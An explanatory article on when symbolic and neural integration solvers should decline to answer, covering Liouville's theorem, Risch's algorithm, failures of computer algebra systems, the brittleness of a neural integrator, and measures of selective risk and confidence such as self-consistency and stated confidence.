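# When approximate symbolic solvers should decline: abstention, silent error and independent checking

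## What does it mean for a mathematical solver to decline?

A mathematical solver is a program that takes a problem, such as an integral or a differential equation, and returns a formula or a number. A solver declines, or abstains, when it indicates that it is not giving an answer. Computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica, Maple and SymPy, manipulate formulas by programmed rules and can return a problem unsolved when no more rules apply. SymPy, a free Python library, then prints the integral as the user typed it, which programmers call an unevaluated integral.

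A learned solver produces its answer with a trained model, using a procedure that has no proof of correctness. The model is a function $f$ that maps every input to some output, so the solver never stops because it has run out of rules. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, remarked that one neural integrator always produces an answer, even for an integral that has none of the kind it was built to find. A learned solver can therefore decline only if its designers add a way to do so, usually a second component that decides whether to release the output. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) treats the combined system as a pair of functions, the solver $f$ and a selector $g$. For a problem $x$, the user receives $f(x)$ if $g(x) = 1$, and the system abstains if $g(x) = 0$. The selector usually compares a confidence score, which ranks answers by how likely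 they are to be right, with a chosen cut-off.

Programmed rules can also produce wrong answers. According to SciML's *Risch Method*, the manual for an integration package in the Julia language, the package may return 0 instead of the correct $\arctan x$ for the integral of $1/(x^2+1)$ if the user switches off one option.

### Elementary functions and proofs that no answer exists

When people ask whether an integral "can be done", they usually mean whether it can be written in elementary functions. These are functions built from a variable and constants using arithmetic, powers and roots, exponentials, logarithms, and the trigonometric functions and their inverses, nested to any depth. The derivative of an elementary function is always elementary, but its integral may not be. A random elementary function probably has no elementary integral, according to *Symbolic Integration*, a page on the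 wiki of the computer algebra system FriCAS.

The standard example is $e^{x^2}$. Churchill (2006), in *Liouville's Theorem on Integration in Terms of Elementary Functions*, derives the impossibility from a theorem of 1835, and Conrad, in *Impossibility theorems for elementary integration*, does the same for $e^{-x^2}$, the bell curve of probability theory. The argument is short once one has the theorem. Liouville showed that an elementary integral can take only a restricted form, and for $e^{x^2}$ that form is $R(x)\,e^{x^2}$, where $R$ is a ratio of polynomials. Differentiating this and cancelling the exponential leaves the condition

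$$R'(x) + 2x\,R(x) = 1.$$

If $R$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree $n$, then $2xR$ has degree $n+1$ and $R'$ has a lower degree, so the left side cannot be the constant 1. If $R$ instead has a denominator that vanishes at some point, then $R'$ grows faster than $2xR$ near that point, so the two cannot cancel and the left side cannot stay equal to 1. Therefore no $R$ satisfies the equation.

This proof concerns the form of the answer. The area under $e^{x^2}$ between 1 and 2 still exists and is about 14.99. For $e^{-x^2}$, FriCAS returns $\tfrac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}(x)$, where erf, the error function, is a standard function outside the elementary class. That works for a user who accepts erf, but the solver should decline if the user insists on elementary functions.

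In 1968 the mathematician Robert Risch turned such case-by-case arguments into a general method. Given an elementary function, the Risch algorithm is meant either to construct an elementary integral or to prove that none exists. Roughly, it treats each exponential, logarithm or root in the integrand as a new variable, uses Liouville's theorem to narrow the possible integrals to a template with unknown coefficients, and solves for the coefficients. If the equations have no solution, no elementary integral exists. The method depends on knowing which expressions are zero. For example, the integrand $(c + 2x)\,e^{x^2}$ might contain the constant $c = \sqrt{5+2\sqrt{6}} - \sqrt{2} - \sqrt{3}$. Squaring $\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}$ gives $5+2\sqrt{6}$, so $c$ is zero and the integral is $e^{x^2}$. A program that took $c$ for a nonzero constant would follow every later step correctly and wrongly conclude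 that no elementary integral exists. No general method can determine whether any given expression is zero, which also limits anyone who checks answers.

### Failure to find an answer, and problems with a defect

No existing program implements the whole Risch algorithm, so an unevaluated integral often means only that the program failed. SymPy's *Integrals* documentation distinguishes the cases by object type. A NonElementaryIntegral guarantees that no elementary integral exists, while a plain unevaluated Integral may mean only that SymPy doesn't yet implement the necessary part of the algorithm. SymPy tries a heuristic method last, and according to the documentation, failure of that method doesn't prove that no elementary integral exists.

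FriCAS stops with an error message when it reaches a part of the integration algorithm that hasn't been implemented. For example, when asked to integrate $\sqrt{1-\log(\sin^2 x)}$, it reports that the implementation is incomplete, because it can neither find an elementary integral nor rule one out. When it returns an integral unevaluated instead, there is "almost surely" no elementary answer, "almost" because the code may have bugs.

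Maple and Mathematica gave users less to go on. When Becker (2000), in *Integration algorithm*, asked on a Usenet forum whether a non-elementary result from Maple meant that no elementary one existed, Manuel Bronstein replied that it did not. Bronstein had programmed much of the integrator in Axiom, the system from which FriCAS descends, and he posted a counterexample:

$$\int \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^4+10x^2-96x-71}}\,dx.$$

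The answer is a single long logarithm, which the integrators of both Maple and Mathematica missed. Replies from 2021 in the same thread show newer versions of both systems finding it. If the 71 is changed to 72, no elementary integral exists, so users couldn't tell from the form of the problem whether a missing result meant that there was no elementary integral or that the system had failed to find it. According to Mathematica's documentation, the system would "essentially always succeed" when an elementary integral existed. A user asked in 2008 whether he could rely on that. In *If Integrate returns no result, can we conclude that no*, Bhuvanesh (2008), replying from the company that makes Mathematica, said no and gave another counterexample.

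Some problems are flawed as stated. "Integrate $ax$" has no definite answer unless it specifies the variable of integration. The answer is $ax^2/2$ if the variable is $x$ and $a^2x/2$ if it is $a$. SymPy sensibly infers a missing variable when the integrand contains only one letter, but it has no basis for choosing between two. Other flaws are harder to spot. The integral of $1/x$ from $-1$ to $1$ diverges, so it has no value in the ordinary sense. A solver that mechanically takes the antiderivative $\log|x|$ and subtracts its values at the endpoints will return 0, which looks reasonable.

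These distinctions matter because they determine what the user should do next. If the solver proves that no elementary integral exists, the user can stop looking for one and accept a special function or a numerical value. If it just fails to find an answer, another program or more time may help. If the problem is ill-posed, it has to be fixed before any solver can help. A user who sees only "no answer" has to guess which of these situations applies.

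### Counting answers and refusals

When a solver can decline, each problem ends in one of four ways: a right answer, a wrong answer, a justified refusal or a needless refusal. A refusal is justified if the solver had no right answer to give, either because none exists or because the output it withheld was wrong. It is needless if the withheld output was right. By this definition, Maple's failure on Bronstein's integral was a justified refusal, because Maple had no correct answer to give. The integral does exist, so it would have been a mistake to read the refusal as proof that it doesn't.

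A wrong answer is a silent error if it arrives with nothing to distinguish it from a right one. Two rates describe how a solver trades these errors against unanswered problems. Give the solver $n$ problems, let $g_i$ be 1 if it answers problem $i$ and 0 if it declines, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if its answer to that problem is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\, g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i}.$$

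Coverage is the share of problems that the solver answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the solver declines every problem, selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, define both as probabilities over all the problems a system might be given, which the sums above estimate from a sample. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure in an answer that the system has accepted, which is the risk that matters to a user who has received an answer.

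In a hypothetical test of 20 integrals, a learned solver answers all 20 and gets 14 right. Its designers then add a selector that withholds five of those answers, four wrong and one right.

| | Answers everything | Same solver with a selector |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 2 |
| Justified refusals | 0 | 4 |
| Needless refusals | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 20/20 = 100% | 15/20 = 75% |
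| Selective risk | 6/20 = 30% | 2/15 ≈ 13% |
| Accuracy (right answers out of 20) | 70% | 65% |

By accuracy the selector made the solver worse. It removed two thirds of the wrong answers, and the only trace in the score is the one right answer it cost. Now suppose a different solver answers all 20 problems and gets 13 right. It also scores 65%, yet its user receives seven wrong answers where the user of the selective system receives two. The reason is visible in the algebra:

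$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk}).$$

The selective system answers 75% of the problems and gets 13/15 of those right, so it solves $0.75 \times 13/15 = 65\%$ of the full set. The solver that always answers also solves 65%, as $1 \times 13/20$. The overall percentage alone therefore doesn't show how often a solver declines or how often its answers are correct.

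Scoring only the answered problems doesn't fix this. The selective system would then score 87%, but a system that answered one easy integral correctly and declined the other 19 would score 100%. Anyone comparing solvers therefore needs both coverage and selective risk. *Calibrated Selective Classification* notes that rejecting more inputs can lower the risk but also lowers coverage. The risk doesn't always fall, however. A selector that held back five outputs at random would lose the same quarter of the coverage and leave the expected selective risk at 30%.

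### When a wrong answer costs more than none

Whether the selector in the example is worth using depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each right answer scores 1, each refusal 0, and each wrong answer $-c$, then answering everything scores $14 - 6c$ and the selective system scores $13 - 2c$. The selector is therefore better when $c$ exceeds one quarter. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is always better than refusing, since a guess is sometimes right.

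Wrong answers do serious harm when they feed a later calculation that nobody inspects. Suppose a solver returns $e^{x^2}/(2x)$ as the integral of $e^{x^2}$, a mistake that students also make, and a program uses it to compute the area between 1 and 2. The result is 12.29, while the true value is 14.99. Later steps would probably not flag the error, because the result is positive, finite and about the right size. If the solver had declined, the program could have switched to numerical integration and got the right number. The risk also grows with the number of steps. If a calculation uses five answers, each with the selective risk of 2/15 from the example, and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is $(13/15)^5$, or about 49%. When the solver declines at a step, the user can at least see which step failed.

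The same wrong formula does little harm to a reader who checks it straight away. Differentiating $e^{x^2}/(2x)$ takes under a minute and gives $e^{x^2} - e^{x^2}/(2x^2)$, where the extra second term shows that the formula is wrong. For that reader, a wrong guess might even be more useful than no answer, because it suggests a form to try.

Davis made his own comparison conditional on this point. He imagined a test of random, enormously complex integrands, most of which have no elementary integral. The neural integrator would be wrong on nearly all of them, while Mathematica would presumably return nothing, so Mathematica would win by a huge margin if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. He didn't run the test, but the condition seems fair for problems of that size. The integrands actually used to test the neural integrator averaged 70 symbols, and few readers would differentiate a candidate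 answer by hand and compare it with an expression that long.

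## Why does a learned solver answer problems it cannot solve?

The neural integrator that Davis criticized is a well-studied learned solver, and how it was built explains why it never declines. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) treated integration as translation, with the integrand as a sentence in one language and the integral as its counterpart in another. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on about 80 million such pairs, without programming the rules of calculus into it.

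### Formulas as sequences

A formula has the structure of a tree. In $2 + 3 \times (5 + 2)$, the first plus sign sits at the root and joins 2 to a product, and the product joins 3 to the sum $5 + 2$. A transformer works on sequences, so Lample and Charton flattened each tree by writing every operator before the things it applies to:

$$+ \;\; 2 \;\; \times \;\; 3 \;\; + \;\; 5 \;\; 2$$

This prefix notation needs no brackets, and each sequence corresponds to exactly one tree. The individual symbols are called tokens.

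The network writes an answer one token at a time. Given the integrand $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability it assigns to the known integrals. A program can get one answer by taking the most probable token at each step. Beam search instead keeps several partial answers, for example ten. It extends each by one token, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until they are complete, which produces a ranked list of candidates.

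The solver's probabilities add up to 1 at each step, whatever the integrand, so it returns a ranked list of answers even when the integrand has no elementary integral. Occasionally the output isn't a well-formed expression, but that happens too rarely to serve as a refusal.

### Training data in which every problem has an answer

The network needed millions of integrands with known integrals, and Lample and Charton made them in three ways.

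- **Forward generation** starts with a random function and asks SymPy to integrate it. If SymPy fails, the function is thrown away.
- **Backward generation** starts with a random function and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function becomes the answer. For example, $x \sin x$ gives the problem $\sin x + x\cos x$.
- **Integration by parts** builds new pairs from old ones. If $F$ and $G$ have derivatives $f$ and $g$, then $\int Fg = FG - \int fG$, so a known integral of $fG$ yields one for $Fg$. With $F = x$ and $G = -\cos x$, the known integral of $\cos x$ gives $\int x \sin x \, dx = -x\cos x + \sin x$.

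The third method covers some simple problems that the second tends to miss. For example, $x^3 \sin x$ has an integral with 15 operators, which a random generator would almost never produce.

All three methods add an integrand to the data only together with its integral. Lample and Charton mention $e^{x^2}$ as a function with no integral in the usual functions, so it can't enter the data. The network therefore never saw an example where the right response was to decline. Keeping the functions that SymPy failed to integrate would not have been enough to supply such examples, because SymPy often fails without showing that no elementary integral exists.

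### High scores on familiar problems

On 5,000 held-out problems from the backward generator, the network's first answer was right 98.4% of the time. Lample and Charton also compared it with Mathematica on 500 such problems. Mathematica solved 84.0% within 30 seconds each, and the network again got 98.4% right.

That comparison gave a timeout the same score as a wrong answer. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025) object to this in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, since only the network produced incorrect answers. The scoring rule from the previous section subtracts a penalty of $c$ for each wrong answer. The network got 492 right and 8 wrong, so it scores $492 - 8c$. Mathematica solved 420 and returned no solution for the other 80, so it scores 420. The network would score higher on these problems if $c$ is below 9, which includes most reasonable penalties.

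The result changes when the problems come from a different generator. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were right.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 93.6 | 10.9 | 85.6 |
| Backward only | 18.9 | 98.4 | 42.9 |
| Backward and by parts | 41.6 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| All three | 89.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 |

The network trained only on backward data got 18.9% of the forward problems right, and the one trained only on forward data got 10.9% of the backward problems right. Under the same penalty, a solver with 18.9% right and 81.1% wrong scores below zero once $c$ exceeds about 0.23, so it would do better to decline every problem.

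Lample and Charton attribute the drop to the lengths of the formulas. Differentiation usually makes a formula longer. For example, $\sin(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))$ has 5 tokens, and its derivative, a product of four cosines, has 17. Backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21, while forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their answers 50. A network trained only on backward pairs learns that integrating shortens an expression, and then fails on simple functions like $x^5 \sin x$.

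They think this is a fault of the data that more varied data can fix. The last row of the table supports this view, but only for problems from the three generators, and a user's problems come from elsewhere.

The network trained on the forward data solved some integrands that SymPy couldn't, even though SymPy had produced every answer in that data.

### Davis's objection and the check by differentiation

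Davis asked what happens when someone slightly changes a backward-generated integrand. The new function almost certainly has no elementary integral, in which case any answer from the network is wrong.

A small change to an integrand can leave it without an elementary integral. The function $(2x^2+1)\,e^{x^2}$ has the integral $x\,e^{x^2}$. Deleting the exponent in $2x^2$ gives $(2x+1)\,e^{x^2}$, which is the sum of $2x\,e^{x^2}$ and $e^{x^2}$. The first term integrates to $e^{x^2}$. If the sum had an elementary integral, subtracting $e^{x^2}$ from that integral would give an elementary integral of the second term, which Liouville's theorem rules out.

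His imagined test of random, enormous integrands applies the same argument on a larger scale. The argument is right about the network alone, but Lample and Charton also had SymPy differentiate each candidate and compare the result with the integrand. They counted a problem as solved if any candidate in the beam passed this check.

They used this check to score answers in their experiments, but a user could also run it and withhold every answer that fails. The solver and the check together would then decline nearly all of Davis's random integrands, as he expected Mathematica to do, and Mathematica's advantage on them would mostly disappear.

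Davis anticipated this reply. The check has to decide whether two very complicated expressions are equal, which requires a powerful simplifier. He also gave an example where simplification comes first:

$$\int \sin^2\!\left(e^{e^x}\right) + \cos^2\!\left(e^{e^x}\right) dx.$$

The integrand equals 1, so the integral is $x$. Charton told him that the system didn't simplify integrands beforehand and couldn't have solved problems like this.

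When the check rejects a candidate, the user still doesn't know whether an elementary integral exists, as with Maple's failure on Bronstein's integral. The check also can't correct a wrong answer, so if the network is often wrong on ordinary problems, the checked system will often decline them.

### Failures next to successes

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) measured how often that happens. It tested the released network, trained on all three kinds of data, on problems close to ones the network could solve. The table gives the percentage of problems the network failed when only its top answer counted, and when one correct answer among 10 or 50 candidates was enough. The coefficients $k$ are whole numbers up to 100.

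| Problems | Top answer | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 x$ and $k_1 \ln(k_2 x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_1 x^{42}$ | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| $k_1 \cos(k_2 x)$ | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| A solved validation problem, multiplied by $k$ | 16.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Sum of two solved validation problems | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Sum of two solved powers | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |

These rates have some error in both directions. Welleck and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if SymPy ran out of time, which hides some failures. SymPy can also fail to recognize a correct answer, which adds false failures.

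The individual mistakes look arbitrary. The network integrated $26x^{42}$ correctly as $\tfrac{26}{43}x^{43}$. For $53x^{42}$ it returned $(x^{44}+x)/x$, which simplifies to $x^{43}+1$, and for $88x^{42}$ it returned $8x^{43}$. It could integrate the constant $-103$, but for $-104$, where the answer is $-104x$, it gave an expression that simplifies to $-48x - 625$.

The sums are more surprising, because integrating a sum requires only adding the integrals of its terms. The network correctly integrated $x^{209}$ as $\tfrac{1}{210}x^{210}$ and $x^{764}$ as $\tfrac{1}{765}x^{765}$. The integral of $x^{209}+x^{764}$ is therefore

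$$\frac{x^{210}}{210} + \frac{x^{765}}{765}, \qquad \text{but the network returned} \qquad \frac{x^{205}}{205}.$$

The derivative of that answer is $x^{204}$, which contains neither of the original powers. At $x = 1$ it equals 1, while the integrand equals 2. Yet the error could go unnoticed in a later calculation. The wrong formula gives an area of 0.00488 between 0 and 1, which is 20% below the true value of about 0.00607 but doesn't look absurd.

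Large exponents make this an unusually hard test, since 99.4% of the positive integers in a sample of the training data lay between 1 and 100. The 15.0% failure rate for sums of two validation problems is probably a better guide to ordinary use, though the rate rose to 79.2% for sums of four.

Ordinary code could split a sum into its terms before calling the network, which would repair the example above but make some solvable problems unsolvable. For example, $(2x^2+1)\,e^{x^2}$ has an elementary integral, but once expanded, neither of its two terms does.

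The solver also failed more often on longer expressions. The training expressions had at most 15 operators, and within that range the top answer failed on 1.6% of problems. The failure rate rose to 10.7% at 20 operators, 37.1% at 30 and 59.2% at 35.

Welleck and colleagues also wrote a search program that repeatedly altered problems and kept the ones the network failed on. It found integrands whose integrals need functions absent from the training data. The integral of $169\sin(4x)/x$, for instance, requires the sine integral, which, like erf, isn't elementary, but the network answered with a combination of a logarithm and a cosine. For $-100x^x$, whose integral has no known formula, it returned $-50x^2$, the integral of $-100x$. Davis had predicted this kind of failure without running the system.

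All this makes it hard to specify which problems the network can solve. Suppose a designer lets it answer only when the integrand has at most 15 operators and no number above 100. That rule admits $53x^{42}$, which the network gets wrong, and excludes $x^{764}$, which it gets right. A narrower rule could admit only families like $k_1 x$, where the tests found no failures, but computer algebra systems already handle those. A selector therefore needs some evidence about the particular answer, not just the form of the problem. The network often assigns high probabilities to its wrong answers, so those probabilities are unreliable evidence.

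### Tests outside the training range since 2025

Those percentages describe one small network from 2019. In *Func-JEPA*, Moreno Arcas (2026) reran the same network on its original test sets and on two collections of problems written by people: the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, and the test suite of Rubi, a rule-based integrator. SymPy verified 97.5% to 99.5% of its answers on the original sets, 56.5% on the contest problems and 28.0% on the Rubi problems. The outside samples were small, with 92 contest problems and 200 from Rubi, but the gap is far too large to blame on chance. Both samples included only problems that Moreno Arcas's own system could represent.

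Overlap between training and test data may explain part of it. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports an analysis in which up to 74% of the original test expressions differed from a training expression only by a constant or a sign. Such a near-copy probably helps but doesn't guarantee success, since the network solved about 84% of the problems that Welleck and colleagues had multiplied by a constant.

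Moreno Arcas also built a new integrator, which represents functions as vectors and counts an answer as exact only if SymPy confirms it. The integrator solved 91.7% of test integrands from the function families used in its training. On integrands derived from larger random expressions, it solved 44.3%, while SymPy solved 71.8%. The 2019 network solved 99.3% of these, because they resembled its own backward-generated training data. A problem outside one learned solver's range can therefore be routine for another.

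Differential equations gave a similar result. The new system found verified solutions for 18.5% of Lample and Charton's first-order test equations and 16.0% of their second-order ones. The networks trained on equations of that kind did so for 94.5% and 91.5%. Extra training on similar expressions and a better search raised the new system's figures only to 25% and 23%.

Barket and colleagues avoid the problem by using their network only to choose among Maple's 13 integration methods. On 70,000 held-out problems, it picked the method with the simplest output nearly 90% of the time. It also outperformed Maple's built-in selector on Maple's internal test suite, which didn't come from the generators that supplied the training data. When the network chooses badly, the user may wait longer or get a more complicated formula, but Maple's own algorithms still compute the integral.

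## Can a solver tell in advance that it will be wrong?

A solver can produce a confidence score without outside help. It can report the probability it assigns to its output, answer the same problem repeatedly and count how often the answers agree, state its confidence as a number, or judge its finished answer in a second pass. A separate predictor can also estimate from the problem alone, before the solver runs, whether the solver will be right.

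A useful score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

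Calibration is separate from ranking. A score is calibrated if answers that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Halving all five scores in the example would change their calibration but not their AUROC. Ranking matters more for deciding when to decline, because designers can choose a cut-off to suit the score's scale.

### The probability of the output

The score that needs the least extra computation is the probability $p(y \mid x)$, which the solver already computes as it writes the answer. It favours short answers, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.99, a 20-token answer scores 0.82 and a 50-token answer scores 0.61. Some designers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which removes this effect of length.

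Welleck and colleagues measured how this probability relates to failure in Lample and Charton's neural integrator. For simple exponential problems of the form $k_1 e^{k_2 x}$, they kept 500 beam search candidates per problem and checked them with SymPy. The top candidate was wrong on roughly 30% of the problems, and on about 3% none of the 500 candidates was correct.

| | No correct answer in 500 | At least one correct answer |
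|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the top candidate | 0.939 | 0.916 |
| Mean probability of the 500th candidate | 0.0000039 | 0.0000035 |
| Total probability of all 500 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The network gave its top answer slightly more probability on the problems it couldn't solve at all. Suppose a selector declines whenever the top candidate's probability $s$ falls below a cut-off $t$. For any score between 0 and 1,

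$$\text{mean of } s = \int_0^1 P(s \ge t)\,dt,$$

so the mean is also the share of problems that pass the cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On average, then, 93.9% of the unsolved problems pass and only 91.6% of the solved ones do. Out of 1,000 problems with 30 unsolved, a cut-off with these average effects would withhold 83, of which only 2 would be unsolved. The unsolved share of the remainder would still be about 3%.

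A cut-off on this score therefore gives no protection against problems the solver can't solve. A group of answers can all be wrong and still have an average probability of 0.939. Two averages can't rule out that a particular cut-off would do better, but nothing in the figures suggests where it would lie. The averages also don't show how well the score separates right top answers from wrong ones, because the second column includes many problems whose correct answer was further down the list.

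Beam search explains at most a small share of the wrong top candidates that Welleck and colleagues examined on forward-generated problems of the kind used in training. It can discard a partial answer that would have led to a better complete one, but in 91.6% of these failures the network gave the known correct integral a lower probability than the wrong top candidate. A perfect search would find the most probable sequence, so it would still rank that wrong answer above the known integral. Better search could have put the known integral first in at most the other 8.4%. When all ten candidates were wrong, the known integral scored below even the tenth in 65.2% of cases.

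A longer list of candidates helps if SymPy checks every entry. On the exponential problems, it reduced failures from about 30% to 3%. SymPy then selects the answer, and the network's probabilities only determine which candidates it checks.

### Agreement among repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency draws $K$ answers, returns the most common one, and uses the share of answers that match it as the score.

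Checking whether repeated samples agree would add little for the neural integrator. If the samples follow the network's own probabilities, an answer with probability 0.939 will turn up about 47 times in 50, whether it is right or wrong. Agreement is more informative for language models that write out their reasoning first, because many lines of reasoning can end in the same answer. It estimates the combined probability of all the lines that lead to that answer, which nobody could add up directly.

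The method also depends on recognizing when two answers are the same, which is easy for whole numbers but harder for formulas. For example, $\tfrac12\sin^2 x$, $-\tfrac12\cos^2 x$ and $-\tfrac14\cos 2x$ are all correct integrals of $\sin x\cos x$ and differ only by constants. A program that compared them as text would report three different answers, and one that compared them as formulas would again have to decide whether an expression is constant or zero.

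Agreement between samples is not a reliable sign of correctness when a model repeats the same mistake, for example because of a misconception or because it has memorized the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On GPQA, at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

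Some of that agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content in only 35% of cases. Checking against another company's model doesn't reliably expose these errors either. On 14 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times. Chance would produce about 5 matches, given how often each model picks each wrong option.

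Agreement predicted correctness better on the AIME than on GPQA for every model. The AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong attempts rarely agree. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness (0 for an uninformative score, 1 for a perfect ordering) ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on the AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. Even a correlation of 0.59 leaves many errors among the answers with high agreement. None of these GPT-4.1 models had the long-reasoning training that newer models receive.

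### Asking for a number

A model can also state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100 next to the answer. This was nearly useless with GPT-4.1 mini on the AIME. Ding obtained a readable number on only 3 of 50 questions, and the numbers were almost constant, with a mean of 92.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, do better. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the average of the two on three mid-sized open models. Suppose four samples answer 204, 204, 204 and 17, with stated confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.95. Agreement is 0.75 because three of the four samples match. Those three have a mean stated confidence of 0.80, so the combined score is 0.775.

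The table gives the AUROC on three mathematics tests: the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice test), GSM8K (school word problems) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams.

| Score | Samples | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AIME | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.787 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.849 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.661 | 0.633 | 0.826 | 0.706 |
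| Agreement | 8 | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| Both | 2 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.895 | 0.842 |
| Both | 8 | 0.887 | 0.824 | 0.941 | 0.884 |

On average, the combined score from two samples did better than either score alone from eight samples. One likely reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, so the stated numbers are needed to rank the many problems on which they agree. Del and colleagues found that the exact weights hardly mattered as long as both scores contributed. The AIME column is uncertain by several points because it covers only 60 questions.

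These are the best results here for a score of this kind on mathematics, but an AUROC of 0.842 still means that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in about one pair out of six.

Users also can't take a solver's stated confidence at face value as a probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examined calibration before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Before training, a small Llama model from 2024 solved 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 71 percentage points. After training, it solved 5.0%, and the gap was 73 points.

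When the software exposes token probabilities, it can extract a finer score from the same statement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write its confidence as a decimal and reads the probability $P(d)$ of each possible first digit $d$. The score is

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right),$$

where the added 0.05 moves each value to the middle of its interval. If the model gives probability 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the score is 0.88, whereas the written digit alone would give 0.95.

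The same work found that calibration depends on the problems. With stated confidence averaged over the samples behind the majority answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.6 points on in-distribution tests and 30.5 on out-of-distribution tests. Extra training reduced the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2, but the out-of-distribution gap was still almost twice as large. A confidence cut-off that works on one set of problems may therefore let through far more errors on another.

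### A second look by the same model

Instead of asking for a number, a designer can show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is true or false. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the prompt contains the question and the model's full earlier response. The score, known as P(True), is the probability of the token that stands for "true". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, divides it by the combined probability of the true and false tokens, so that other possible outputs don't affect it:

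$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

Phalod tested five small open models on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Neither is a mathematics test, so the results show only how the method can behave. The table gives the share of wrong answers that remained after Qwen-7B, the best of the five, declined the 20% of questions with the lowest scores.

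| Score | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | 0.369 | 0.444 |
| Second look | 0.271 | 0.395 |
| Summed log-probability | 0.235 | 0.375 |

On ARC-Challenge, the second look identified wrong answers much better than the average log-probability did. Qwen-7B got 398 of 1,000 questions wrong. Of the 200 answers it would decline after a second look, 181 were wrong, compared with 103 of the 200 it would decline using the average log-probability. The gain on TruthfulQA was smaller, from 116 wrong answers among the 200 declined to 155.

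The summed log-probability needs no second pass and left fewer errors than the second look on both tests. By AUROC, it ranked answers better on TruthfulQA (0.742 to 0.667) but worse on ARC-Challenge (0.753 to 0.886). Phalod also used it to choose the answers, so its results cover a different set of answers. If 398 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the system declines 200, at least 198 errors remain among the other 800, an error rate of 0.248. The summed score reached 0.235 on ARC-Challenge, which was possible only because it had chosen more right answers.

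The second look made performance worse for other models. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell from 0.562 with the average log-probability to 0.363, so its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones. The AUROC of a DeepSeek model about as large as Qwen-7B fell from 0.614 to 0.494. Rewording the prompt lowered a smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.620 to 0.548. Phalod suggests, as an interpretation that the experiment didn't test, that a model may detect its own shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood.

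On questions about tables of data, a second look at the answer was little better than chance at detecting errors. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models. One of them, a Gemini model, reached 0.812 when it just stated its confidence.

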